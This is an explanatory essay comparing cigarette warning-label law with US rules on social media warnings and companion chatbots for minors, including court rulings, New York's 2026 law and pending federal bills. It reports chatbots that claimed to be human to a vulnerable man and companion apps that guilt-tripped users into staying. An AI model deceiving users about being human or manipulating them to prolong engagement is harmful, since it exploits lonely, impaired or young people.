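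Lisa Wood, a federal judge in Georgia, struck down the rule in August 2025 for a reason unrelated to free speech. The FDA had not released all the raw data behind the rule, so the public could not comment properly on the proposal (Tobacco Reporter, *Georgia Judge Vacates FDA Graphic Cigarette Warning Rule*). Wood rejected most of the companies' other arguments, including the claim that the FDA had exceeded its authority.

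That claim succeeded in Texas. The Act requires each pack to carry "one of the following labels" and then lists nine, but the FDA had kept only two of those and written nine of its own, for a total of 11. According to the FDA's *Cigarette Labeling and Health Warning Requirements*, the new warnings cover some lesser-known risks, including cataracts, bladder cancer and diabetes. This made sense as public education, because people learn more from a warning about a risk they had not heard of.

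The Texas judge put the rule on hold in January 2025, and the Fifth Circuit upheld that order on August 18, 2026. In *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration*, Judge Don Willett (2026) compared the Act's list of warnings to a restaurant menu that offers a choice of nine side dishes, which no ordinary diner would take as permission to order a tenth. The FDA pointed out that the Act lets it "adjust" the text of the warnings, but the court replied that adjusting does not mean adding.

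The FDA's rule was meant to inform people, not to change their behavior. That aim had helped the agency under the First Amendment, but it now led the court to see little harm in delay, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons' *FDA’s Graphic Warnings Rule for Cigarette Packaging Remains on Hold*. Changing every pack, by contrast, would cost the companies money they could never recover from the government.

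The August ruling is preliminary. The court found only that the companies will probably win. It did not decide whether the FDA could have rewritten the nine warnings without adding to them, and it left the 2024 decision on the First Amendment in place.

The FDA has appealed the Georgia decision to the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for that region. Both sides had filed briefs by April 2026, but there was no reported ruling by early December. According to Law360's *Philip Morris USA Inc., et al v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, R.J. Reynolds and other companies have told the court that Philip Morris should not be the only company exempt from the warnings, because customers might think its cigarettes were safer. These companies evidently expect the pictures to influence buyers.

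To revive the rule, the FDA would have to overcome both the Georgia decision and the Texas order. If it has to write another rule, the new warnings can't take effect until 15 months later, according to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight.

### Wording that only Congress can change

The current American warnings have been on packs for 41 years. The FTC's staff had judged their predecessor "worn out" after 11.

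Much of the delay comes from how Congress wrote the laws. The 1984 Act fixed the exact words, so no agency could add a warning about addiction when the Surgeon General recommended one in 1988. The 2009 Act included that warning but tied it to the pictures, so even "Cigarettes are addictive," which makes sense without a picture, cannot take effect until a picture rule is upheld in court.

Fixed wording is one of several causes. The FDA took about seven years to propose a second rule after losing the first case, and the Georgia decision is unrelated to the number of warnings. The agency could also have avoided the dispute over its authority by using the nine sentences as Congress wrote them.

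When the Fifth Circuit heard the case in February 2026, Judge Leslie Southwick asked whether there was a middle ground between "chiseling in stone" the text Congress had passed and allowing the FDA such large changes (Bloomberg Law, *Fifth Circuit Mulls FDA's Power in Cigarette Health Warning Rule*, 2026). A legislature can create that middle ground by naming the risks that warnings must cover and expressly letting an agency revise their wording, number and design as evidence changes. California's SB 243 instead puts its mild warning about chatbots and "some minors" in the statute, so the legislature would have to amend the law to strengthen it.

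## Warnings on social media and chatbots, 2024 to 2026

Minnesota, California, New York and Colorado have passed laws requiring health warnings on social media, but as of early December 2026, none was enforcing its law. A federal judge blocked Colorado's, Minnesota agreed to wait for a ruling, and California's and New York's had not yet taken effect. Laws on companion chatbots require less. New York and California already make operators tell users that the chatbot is not human, but there is little evidence that such notices change how people use it.

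### Four state laws

In June 2024 Vivek Murthy, then the US Surgeon General, called for warning labels on social media. MPR News' *Pop-up warnings on social media?* (2026) reports that he cited research linking prolonged use to worse mental health, eating disorders and body-image problems among children and adolescents. A national label would have required an act of Congress, and states acted first.

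Colorado passed a similar law for minors in 2024, before Minnesota did, although MPR News calls Minnesota the first state to require such labels. Under Colorado's law, a platform can comply by showing a notice to users who say they are under 18. The notice appears once they have spent an hour on the platform in a day, or if they are using it between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and it reappears at least every 30 minutes. It must explain how social media affects the developing brain and young people's health. Companies choose the wording but must support it with peer-reviewed research or material from a state collection. A violation can cost up to $20,000, and each user counts as a separate violation.

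Minnesota's law, passed in 2025, covers adults too. Its label begins "THE STATE OF MINNESOTA REQUIRES THIS MESSAGE". The label says that "some studies" have linked "too much social media use" to anxiety, depression and "harm to diet, sleep, and body image", and gives the number of a crisis line. Users must acknowledge it before they can go on. Representative Zack Stephenson, a sponsor of the law, predicted that people would come to see social media companies as they now see the tobacco companies of the 1950s and 1960s.

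California's law, AB 56, takes effect in January 2027 and requires the warning closest to a modern cigarette label. When a young user first opens a platform each day, the warning must fill at least a quarter of the screen for ten seconds, unless the user dismisses it. After three hours of use, an unskippable warning must fill three-quarters of the screen for 30 seconds, and it must reappear every hour after that. New York's law applies to platforms that keep young people scrolling with features such as autoplay and endless feeds.

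Minnesota's statute requires the label each time a user "accesses" a platform, so how often people would see it depends on what counts as access. If opening an app counts, someone who does so 20 times a day would dismiss the label 7,300 times a year, about as often as a pack-a-day smoker sees the pack. But the state's lawyers describe the label as appearing when users sign in, and under that reading the many people who stay signed in on their phones for months would hardly ever see it.

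### Why a judge blocked Colorado's notice

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta, Snap, Reddit and YouTube, sued Colorado in August 2025. That November, federal judge William Martínez blocked the notice two months before it was due to start (*Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2025).

The outcome depended on whether the notice was commercial speech. If so, Colorado could rely on the lenient *Zauderer* test, which the FDA's picture warnings passed in 2024. Otherwise, the state had to satisfy strict scrutiny by showing that the notice was the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling purpose.

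Martínez used three factors from a 1983 Supreme Court case about mailed advertisements for contraceptives. Speech is more likely to be commercial if it is an advertisement, refers to a particular product and serves the speaker's economic interest. Colorado's notice met none of these criteria because it did not advertise anything, it concerned social media in general, and companies had a financial reason not to show it.

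Under that reasoning, the FDA's warning that smoking causes head and neck cancer would not be commercial speech either, since it also sells nothing, names no brand and may drive away the manufacturer's customers. But the Fifth Circuit treated it as commercial speech because it comes attached to a product for sale.

Martínez was more persuasive on whether the notice would interrupt commercial speech. Colorado argued that the whole relationship between a platform and its users is commercial, because users give their attention and data in exchange for the service. The judge replied that newspapers also sell their readers' attention, and that doesn't make their articles commercial speech. Platforms also select and arrange what people post, which the Supreme Court described as expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). On this view, a health notice on Facebook is more like a government message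 on a newspaper's letters page than a label on a cigarette pack.

Colorado had a compelling interest in children's health, but it lost because it could have delivered the message itself, and the same law had already set up a collection of educational material. Martínez accepted that a notice from the companies might work better, but doubted that the difference was "great enough to overcome the exacting strict scrutiny standard," in a passage quoted by the Denver Gazette. The difference could be large, though, because research supports placing warnings close to the hazard, and teenagers using social media are unlikely to be looking at a state website.

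Martínez found that the notice was not commercial speech, so *Zauderer* did not apply, and even an entirely true notice could have failed. The ruling did not decide whether social media harms teenagers.

A court can block a warning even if it treats the warning as commercial speech. Texas required pornography sites to display health warnings and check visitors' ages. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit decided that the warnings were commercial speech but blocked them because their scientific claims were disputed. It allowed the age checks, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2025. In that case the limit on access was easier to defend than the label, whereas the label-first sequence would lead a legislature to expect the opposite.

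Colorado has appealed to the Tenth Circuit. According to MediaPost's *Colorado Battles Tech Group Over Media Warnings* (2026), the state now stresses that companies would be disclosing facts about "their own products". This answers the judge's point that the notice refers to no particular product. Opponents outside the industry, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, told the court that the message would be "neither factual nor uncontroversial" (MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026)). No decision had been reported by early December.

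### The fight over Minnesota's label

Minnesota's health department issued its first set of warnings in February 2026. They filled four pages and covered subjects from sleep to endless scrolling. One read, "when something feels wrong online, it probably is," according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026). NetChoice sued in April, and on June 1 the department replaced all the warnings with the single label now in dispute.

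The new text is much easier to defend because it makes a narrower claim and attributes it to the state, much as the 1970 cigarette label attributed its judgment to the Surgeon General. The department could make the change quickly because the legislature had let it write and revise the label without a public comment period. This flexibility avoids the trouble Congress created by fixing the wording of cigarette warnings in statute. But NetChoice's *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that it also prevents companies from knowing what they will have to display next.

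The Minnesota Attorney General's *Brief in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026) treats signing in as a sale, in which the user gets access and the platform gets data and a chance to show advertisements. The brief compares the warning label to the suicide prevention pamphlets that a Maryland county required gun shops to hand out, a requirement that a federal appeals court upheld in 2024. The comparison is reasonable, but a social media user clicks past the label to read what other people have written, whereas the pamphlet comes with a gun. The court will have to decide whether the sale or the access to other people's speech matters more.

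The parties also disagree about whether the label is "factual and uncontroversial", as *Zauderer* requires. Minnesota concedes that studies have not definitively proved that social media causes poor mental health. It argues that the label claims only a correlation, which hardly anyone disputes. NetChoice replies that the label leaves out how strong the link is, which users the studies covered and how much use is "too much". Both sides quote the Surgeon General's 2023 advisory, Minnesota for its reference to a "profound risk of harm" and NetChoice for its list of "evidence gaps".

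Minnesota has the better argument on the wording of the label alone. Congress's first cigarette warning hedged about a danger that was already established, whereas Minnesota's hedging fits the research the state relies on. The button underneath is the weak point, because the statute makes users acknowledge "the potential for harm" and continue "despite the risk", which suggests that the platform itself causes the harm. The state has admitted that it can't yet prove causation.

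Minnesota blames the companies for part of this uncertainty. In a 2019 Meta study, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project, although an employee warned that ending it would look like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. The study's finding is some evidence that using Facebook contributes to these problems, but the participants knew they had given it up and may have expected to feel better, and the break lasted only a week.

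The last dispute is over the burden on companies. A court struck down San Francisco's warning for sugary drinks partly because it had to fill 20 percent of each advertisement. Minnesota's law doesn't specify a size, font or color for its label. NetChoice objects that adults can never turn the label off and that companies can't disavow it. The objection about disavowal is overstated, since the law prohibits only additions that make the label harder to see.

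The law took effect on July 1, 2026, and no court has put it on hold. The attorney general's office agreed not to enforce it immediately, to give the judge time to consider the state's request to dismiss the case. In August the state, still seeking dismissal, argued that there was "little risk that the Act will chill speech" (MediaPost's *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate* (2026)). No ruling had been reported by early December.

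NetChoice has since challenged the other two laws. It sued over AB 56 in October (Bilyk, 2026, *No 1st Amend exception for CA*) and over New York's law in November, citing the Colorado decision (Law360, *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*).

### What the chatbot laws require

Three states have laws that require companion chatbots to identify themselves. The table shows when users must receive the notice.

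| Law | First notice that the chatbot is not human | Reminders during a long conversation |
|---|---|---|
| New York, in force since November 2025 | All users, at the start, but no more than once a day | Every three hours |
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Users who could reasonably mistake it for a human | Every three hours for known minors, with a suggestion to take a break |
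| Washington, from January 2027 | All users, at the start | Every three hours, or every hour for minors |

All three also require a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide, including a referral to a crisis service. A chatbot can give the crisis number to someone who has just written about wanting to die, but only if it interprets the message correctly. Warnings on cigarette packs can't be targeted this way, and Minnesota's social media label would show the number to every user, most of whom don't need it.

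The identity notices are disclosure notices, because they make no claim about harm. California's vague sentence that companion chatbots may not suit some minors is the closest these laws come to a health warning. The GUARD Act, as introduced in the Senate in October 2025, would require an identity notice at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes. It would also require another disclosure notice, stating that the chatbot does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services.

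A plain notice that a chatbot is not human should be easier to defend in court than Colorado's, because the fact is not scientifically disputed and concerns the product the person is using. Courts may also be more willing to treat such rules as regulating commercial speech. California requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, and Minnesota's brief cites a March 2026 decision that treated this requirement as a regulation of commercial speech. California's sentence about "some minors" is more open to challenge, since a company could call it an opinion.

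Reminders every three hours will miss many heavy users. A teenager who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every night spends 14 hours a week with it and never receives one. Washington's hourly rule would trigger a reminder every night. A rule like Colorado's would too, because it counts a user's total time on a platform each day, whereas the chatbot laws count the length of one continuing conversation.

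### Whether notices change behavior

TikTok gives teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, after which they must enter a passcode to continue. According to internal documents from a Kentucky lawsuit, which NPR reported in 2024, the feature reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a drop of about 1.4 percent. The prompt carried no health message, so a warning might do better, but the result suggests that interrupting teenagers while they are using the app and requiring them to act does little to reduce their use.

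Experiments on AI labels have mostly measured what people think of a message, not how long they keep talking to a chatbot. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. Some participants were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and others saw no label. The arguments moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, so in terms of the C-HIP model they noticed and understood it, but it did not significantly change how far they were persuaded.

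Labels change how emotional support feels. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described emotional experiences and received sympathetic replies. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told participants that humans had written some of them. People found the same kind of reply more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written it. The difference was greatest for replies that expressed shared feeling and care, which companion chatbots specialize in.

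An identity notice might therefore weaken attachment, even if it does little to make people doubt what a chatbot tells them. But these participants were comparing an AI with a human. Someone who has chosen a companion app already knows it is an AI, and may already value its sympathy less for that reason. Neither study tested the kind of reminder the laws require, which reappears every few hours over months of use.

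### Whether reminders could hurt lonely users

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study technology and health, object to mandatory reminders in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026). They argue that most companion users know they are talking to software, so they learn nothing from a reminder. Reminders may also hurt people who confide in a chatbot because nobody else will listen, since they have to read every few hours that nobody is listening there either. Some people open up to a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, and a reminder could deepen their reliance on it.

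Knowing that a chatbot is not a person may not be enough to protect a user. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. *The New York Times* reported that he knew it was not a real person, and that a message above every chat reminded users that the characters' words were made up. One case can't show what such notices do in general, but his death is hard to attribute to confusion about whether the chatbot was human.

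Other users are confused, however. In 2025 Reuters reported on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man whose thinking had been impaired since a stroke. A Meta chatbot with the persona of a young woman repeatedly told him it was real and gave him an address in New York. He set out for the address, fell on the way and later died of his injuries. The chat had opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts had pushed the notice off the screen. Repeating it would at least have given him, or a relative looking at the phone, another chance to see it.

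The risk that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo describe and the benefit of a reminder every three hours are both plausible but untested. Their argument is strongest against reminders on a fixed timer, which can appear while someone is describing a bereavement. It is much weaker against a notice at the start of a conversation or a requirement that a chatbot answer honestly when asked whether it is human.

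### A notice inside the conversation

Unlike the printed warning on a cigarette pack, a notice in a chatbot can vary with the user's age, the hour or the subject of the conversation. The operator could suggest a break after midnight but, during a crisis, interrupt only to offer help. To do this it would have to monitor intimate conversations closely, and a company that can tell when a user is lonely can also use that knowledge to keep the user talking.

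Chatbot operators could also measure a notice's effects by randomly varying its wording or how often it appears, and see within weeks who logs off, who returns and who follows a link to a crisis line. Researchers had no comparison group for the first cigarette label. From July 2027, SB 243 will require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they have issued, but it does not require them to test the break reminders or publish the results.

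The greatest disadvantage of a chatbot warning is that the product itself can undercut it by replying to a user who has just read it, whereas cigarette warnings were undercut by advertisements. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular companion apps replied to 1,200 goodbyes. In more than a third of cases, the chatbot tried to keep the user from leaving, for instance by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something the user would miss. In experiments with 3,300 adults, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. A teenager who reads California's suggestion to take a break and types "good night" could get one of these replies.

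One of the six apps, designed for mental wellness, did not use these tactics, so the tactics are a design choice that a law could address. The GUARD Act, as introduced, would partly address them by forbidding chatbots to claim to be human. It would not stop a chatbot that discloses it is software from pressing the user to stay.

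## Laws that keep minors from chatbots, 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, New York began requiring companion chatbots to tell users that they are not talking to a human. Less than a year later, it adopted a law that bars chatbots from flattering minors, claiming to be their friends or using what the minors confided the day before. For tobacco, Congress required the first warning label in 1965 but did not make states enforce their age limits on sales until 1992, 27 years later.

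State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced New York's new bill in January 2026, within three months of the first notices. That was too soon to know whether the notices worked, so their results were not the reason for the bill. She wrote it with the state attorney general's office and the advocacy group Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*.

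### The deaths that prompted the laws

Lawmakers were responding mainly to the deaths of teenagers. Sewell Setzer's mother sued Character.AI in October 2024, and Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Raine, a 16-year-old who lived in California, had been using ChatGPT before he took his own life. His parents later campaigned for New York's law, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, she shared a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had hidden his intentions from his parents, "but he had spoken to a chatbot about it" (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

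Character.AI and Google settled several lawsuits involving minors in January 2026. That October, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, as ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reported.

These cases suggest that a chatbot can respond dangerously to a teenager in crisis, but they can't show how often this happens. Surveys show only how many young people use chatbots. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion and 52 percent used one at least a few times a month. In a RAND study, 19.2 percent of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

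When Congress raised the tobacco age to 21, about 6 percent of high-school students smoked cigarettes. Around half of teenagers regularly use companion chatbots, so limits on chatbots will give many more young people a reason to look for a way around the rules.

### Companies that acted first

On October 29, 2025, the day after Senator Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. Until then they could chat for up to two hours a day, and afterward they could still use its characters to make videos and stories. The company said minors were less than 10 percent of its users, so it was giving up little of its audience to reduce a large legal risk.

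Meta said in January 2026 that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters, though not to its general assistant. Anthropic's terms already restricted its chatbot, Claude, to adults.

No law required any of this, and a company can reverse its own rule at any time. A company that excludes minors may lose them to a competitor that does not, so even a cautious company has some reason to want a law that binds everyone.

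### The bill California vetoed

In 2025, California's legislature passed AB 1064, a bill to limit access, in the same session as SB 243, which requires notices. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms. These included encouraging self-harm, holding sexual conversations and putting agreement with the child ahead of the facts.

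Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on October 13, 2025, the day he signed SB 243. He supported AB 1064's aim but feared that such broad restrictions could unintentionally keep minors from using these products at all. His worry was reasonable, because chatbots sometimes give replies that their makers did not expect, and few companies could promise that a harmful reply was unforeseeable. The safest way to comply might have been to bar all minors.

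In September 2026 Newsom signed a law under which developers must assess how their chatbots could harm children, explain what they did to remove those dangers, and let an independent auditor check their work. According to LaCasse, it also bars emotionally manipulative behavior and requires better parental controls. A company can comply with much of this law by following the right procedures, whereas complying with New York's law depends mostly on what the chatbot does.

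### What New York's law covers

New York's Senate unanimously passed S9051B in June 2026, and the Assembly passed it a day later, according to Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids*. Hochul signed the bill on October 28, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The law applies to any "covered AI companion", which the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines as any generative AI system that users can write or speak to in ordinary language and that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". On its face, the definition covers companion apps, ChatGPT and nearly every other general chatbot, although no court has interpreted it yet.

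The law lists 12 categories of "unsafe" features, grouped here by subject.

| Subject | What the chatbot may not do |
|---|---|
| Posing as a person | Suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions; deceive minors about being a machine |
| Relationship with the user | Claim a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user; offer personal opinions or emotional appeals; flatter; raise the user's emotions unprompted |
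| Memory and engagement | Use health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago; put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails |
| Dangerous or sexual content | Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help; produce or facilitate sexually explicit material |
| Later additions | Anything else the attorney general identifies by regulation as simulating companionship or deceiving minors |

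Some of these categories are much clearer than others. Almost anyone can recognize a chatbot that urges a child to keep secrets. It is harder to say whether "Great question!" is flattery, or whether a tutor that prefers a student's second draft is giving a personal opinion. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins."

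The memory rule could make teenagers less safe. If a teenager mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday, the rule, read literally, would stop the chatbot from taking them into account on Tuesday. The attorney general can issue regulations to carry out the law, and one on this problem would be useful.

The law exempts systems that a business uses internally. It also exempts chatbots that handle customer service or give information about a business's products, and chatbots that provide "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", but both kinds must be unable to discuss anything else. For example, a shop's help bot that will also talk about football is not exempt.

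Business groups had objected that the bill was too broad. The Business Council of New York State warned in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version would cover homework tools, language-learning apps, coding assistants and customer-service bots. The final law exempts customer-service bots that stick to that purpose. To be exempt, a tutoring app would have to argue that it provides "research or technical assistance" and refuse to discuss anything else. Without the exemption, it can still teach minors, but it can't offer them the 12 features.

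The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wanted the law to protect only children under 13 (Sepe, 2026, *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*). That age limit would have left out both Setzer, who was 14, and Raine.

### The choice New York gives companies

The law requires a company either to limit the 12 features to users it has checked and found to be adults or to remove the features for everyone in New York. A company that removes them does not need to check anyone's age, although news reports said that the law makes companies verify their users' ages.

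A company that keeps the features can accept a user's claim to be a minor but must verify a claim to be an adult. It must offer more than one way to prove age, including one that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must generally delete the information afterward. Adults who refuse to prove their age will get the same restricted chatbot as minors.

The law defines a "covered minor" as someone the company actually knows to be under 18. If a 15-year-old fools a permitted age check, the company has not broken the law unless it learns the user's real age. The law punishes companies for failing to check ages, so keeping minors out depends heavily on the quality of the check.

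Only the attorney general can sue under the law. According to BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service, the original bill would have let individuals sue as well. Penalties run up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law does not specify whether violations are counted per user, conversation or message. If they are counted per user, a company that offered the features to 1,000 New Yorkers without checking their ages could owe up to $25 million.

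New York's 2025 law on notices and crisis referrals stays in force alongside the new one, for users of all ages.

### Barring a feature and barring a product

The GUARD Act would let a 16-year-old use a general assistant for homework but not an AI companion, so access to a chatbot would depend on whether it met the definition of a companion. New York restricts features instead, and would let the same teenager use either kind of chatbot as long as it didn't flatter, pretend to be human or do anything else on the list.

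The two approaches have almost the same result for an app that offers little except a simulated relationship, because not much remains once the prohibited features are removed. They differ most for general assistants, which many teenagers use for both schoolwork and comfort. If a product ban excludes these assistants, teenagers can still turn to them for comfort, and if it includes them, teenagers also lose the help with schoolwork. New York's approach tries to restrict the comfort and leave the schoolwork help available. It also covers a general assistant that starts behaving like a companion partway through a conversation.

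Age-of-sale laws bar the sale of any tobacco product to people under a set age. Congress has also regulated a single feature of cigarettes by banning fruit and candy flavors, which appealed to young people, in the 2009 Act. That ban applied to buyers of all ages, so clerks did not have to decide who could buy flavored cigarettes.

Compliance with a feature rule is harder to check than compliance with a sales ban. When an underage volunteer asks for cigarettes, the clerk either sells them or refuses. A chatbot may give 50 acceptable replies and then flatter the user, and it may answer the same message differently the next day. Unlike shop inspectors, chatbot inspectors can use software to send thousands of test messages cheaply, but they would still need a standard for how many bad replies amount to a prohibited feature. The law covers features that produce such replies "at any point", which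 suggests that one might be enough.

ITIF opposes blanket bans and age verification, which it considers ineffective ideas borrowed from social media regulation. It prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms. New York's rule on encouraging self-harm is a good example of such a safeguard, but its rule on personal opinions is not.

### The competing bills in Congress

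The GUARD Act has gone further than any other federal proposal to bar minors from AI companions. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Its cosponsors range from conservative Republican Tom Cotton to liberal Democrat Chris Murphy (U.S. Congress, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026*, 2026).

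The bill would require everyone, including adults, to verify their age to use an AI chatbot, K-12 Dive reports. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicited them to harm themselves. K-12 Dive gives the maximum penalty as $100,000 per offense, lower than the $250,000 per violation in the text that Hawley offered the committee.

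Other bills would let minors keep using chatbots under certain conditions.

| Bill | Main rule for minors and chatbots | Furthest stage reported |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | No AI companions | Senate Judiciary Committee, April 2026 |
| KIDS Act | Notice that the chatbot is AI | Passed the House, June 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act | Parental consent and supervised family accounts | Senate Commerce Committee, August 2026 |
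| Youth AI Privacy Act | No advertising; limits on memory | Senate Commerce Committee, August 2026 |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Safety, privacy and parental controls | Introduced in the Senate, June 2026 |
| Kim-Husted bill | Parental safeguards; no romantic interactions | Introduced in the Senate, July 2026 |

The House passed the KIDS Act, a package of online safety measures, by 267 votes to 117 on June 29. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) describes the act's main chatbot provision, a disclosure notice. An earlier version would also have made chatbots suggest a break after three hours and stopped them from posing as doctors or therapists, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*. The House's chatbot rule is milder than those several states already had.

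On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee approved four bills by voice vote. Two deal directly with chatbots, a third would order a study of AI toys, and the fourth, the Kids Online Safety Act, would make platforms take reasonable precautions against harms to minors that they could foresee. A fifth bill, on age checks for pornography sites, won 15–13 but needed a second vote because too few members were present in person, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

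The CHATBOT Act would require a parent's consent before a teenager could open an account, and it would let parents with family accounts oversee their child's use. The company would have to notify these parents if their child appeared suicidal. That requirement could save a life when the parents don't know that anything is wrong, but it could also stop some teenagers from confiding in a chatbot, particularly those who are having problems with their parents.

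Senators disagreed about how much a chatbot should remember. Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, argued that parents should be able to allow longer memory because it helps with activities such as learning a language. Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, replied that unlimited memory posed risks to children (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). New York avoids part of this conflict by restricting only health and personal information, so a chatbot there may presumably remember a student's mistakes in French.

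The committee also weakened the Youth AI Privacy Act by removing users' right to sue, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that supports the bill.

By early December there was no report of a Senate vote on any of these bills. Senators still hoped to pass one online safety measure as part of the annual defense bill, but that measure concerns lawsuits over child sexual exploitation, not chatbots (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse.

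The states have moved faster. LaCasse reports that twelve had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026. Most of the 2026 bills still rely on disclosure notices, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). New York's restrictions on design therefore remain unusual.

### Bans in schools

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States, New York City and Los Angeles, announced limits on students' use of AI. New York City banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026).

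These school bans cover educational tools that the laws on companion chatbots mostly try to exempt. A school can block websites on its network and take chatbots out of its lessons, but it has little control over what students do at home. A ban therefore changes almost nothing for a teenager who talks to a companion every night, though it can have more effect on schoolwork done in class.

### Rules in other countries

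Italy restricted the companion chatbot Replika before any American state required a notice on such apps. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's developer to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app did not check ages. The authority fined the company €5 million in 2025. It acted under existing European privacy rules and needed no new chatbot law.

Australian industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require AI companion services to keep children from sexual material and from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Companies that ignore the codes risk penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s does not cover standalone chatbots, because it applies to services that connect users with one another.

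China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 that relied on parents, as the CHATBOT Act does. A minor would have needed a guardian's consent to use an AI service for emotional companionship, and guardians would have been able to set time limits. The draft would also have required companies to identify likely minors, even when users did not give their age, and switch them to a special mode.

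The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act of 2023 shows that a law written for one technology can fail to cover another. It covers chatbots that search the web, produce pornography or let users share generated content with others. As passed, it might not cover a child's private conversation with a companion chatbot, which is American legislators' main concern. The government said in early 2026 that it would close this gap.

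None of these countries has to satisfy the First Amendment, so an American state could copy their rules and still lose in court.

### Whether a state can keep speech from minors

Laws that keep minors from chatbots raise a free-speech question that bans on selling cigarettes to minors do not, because chatbots produce words and minors have First Amendment rights.

The Supreme Court has allowed states to keep sexual material from minors since *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968). In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that minors have no right to see such material, so a state may require proof of age. Adults do have that right, but the Court considered the burden on them incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny, which the government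 often passes, instead of strict scrutiny, which it usually fails.

The Court had treated violent content differently. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), it struck down a California law that banned selling violent video games to minors and required an "18" label on the package. The majority held that states could not create a new category of speech forbidden only to children. It also found that the research showed at most a correlation between violent games and aggression, not causation.

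*Brown* is a stronger argument for requiring warning labels before age limits than the history of tobacco is. New Jersey could ban cigarette sales to children in 1883 without proving harm, but a state that restricts minors' access to speech may first have to produce strong evidence. Requiring labels first would allow time to gather that evidence, but only if someone does the research.

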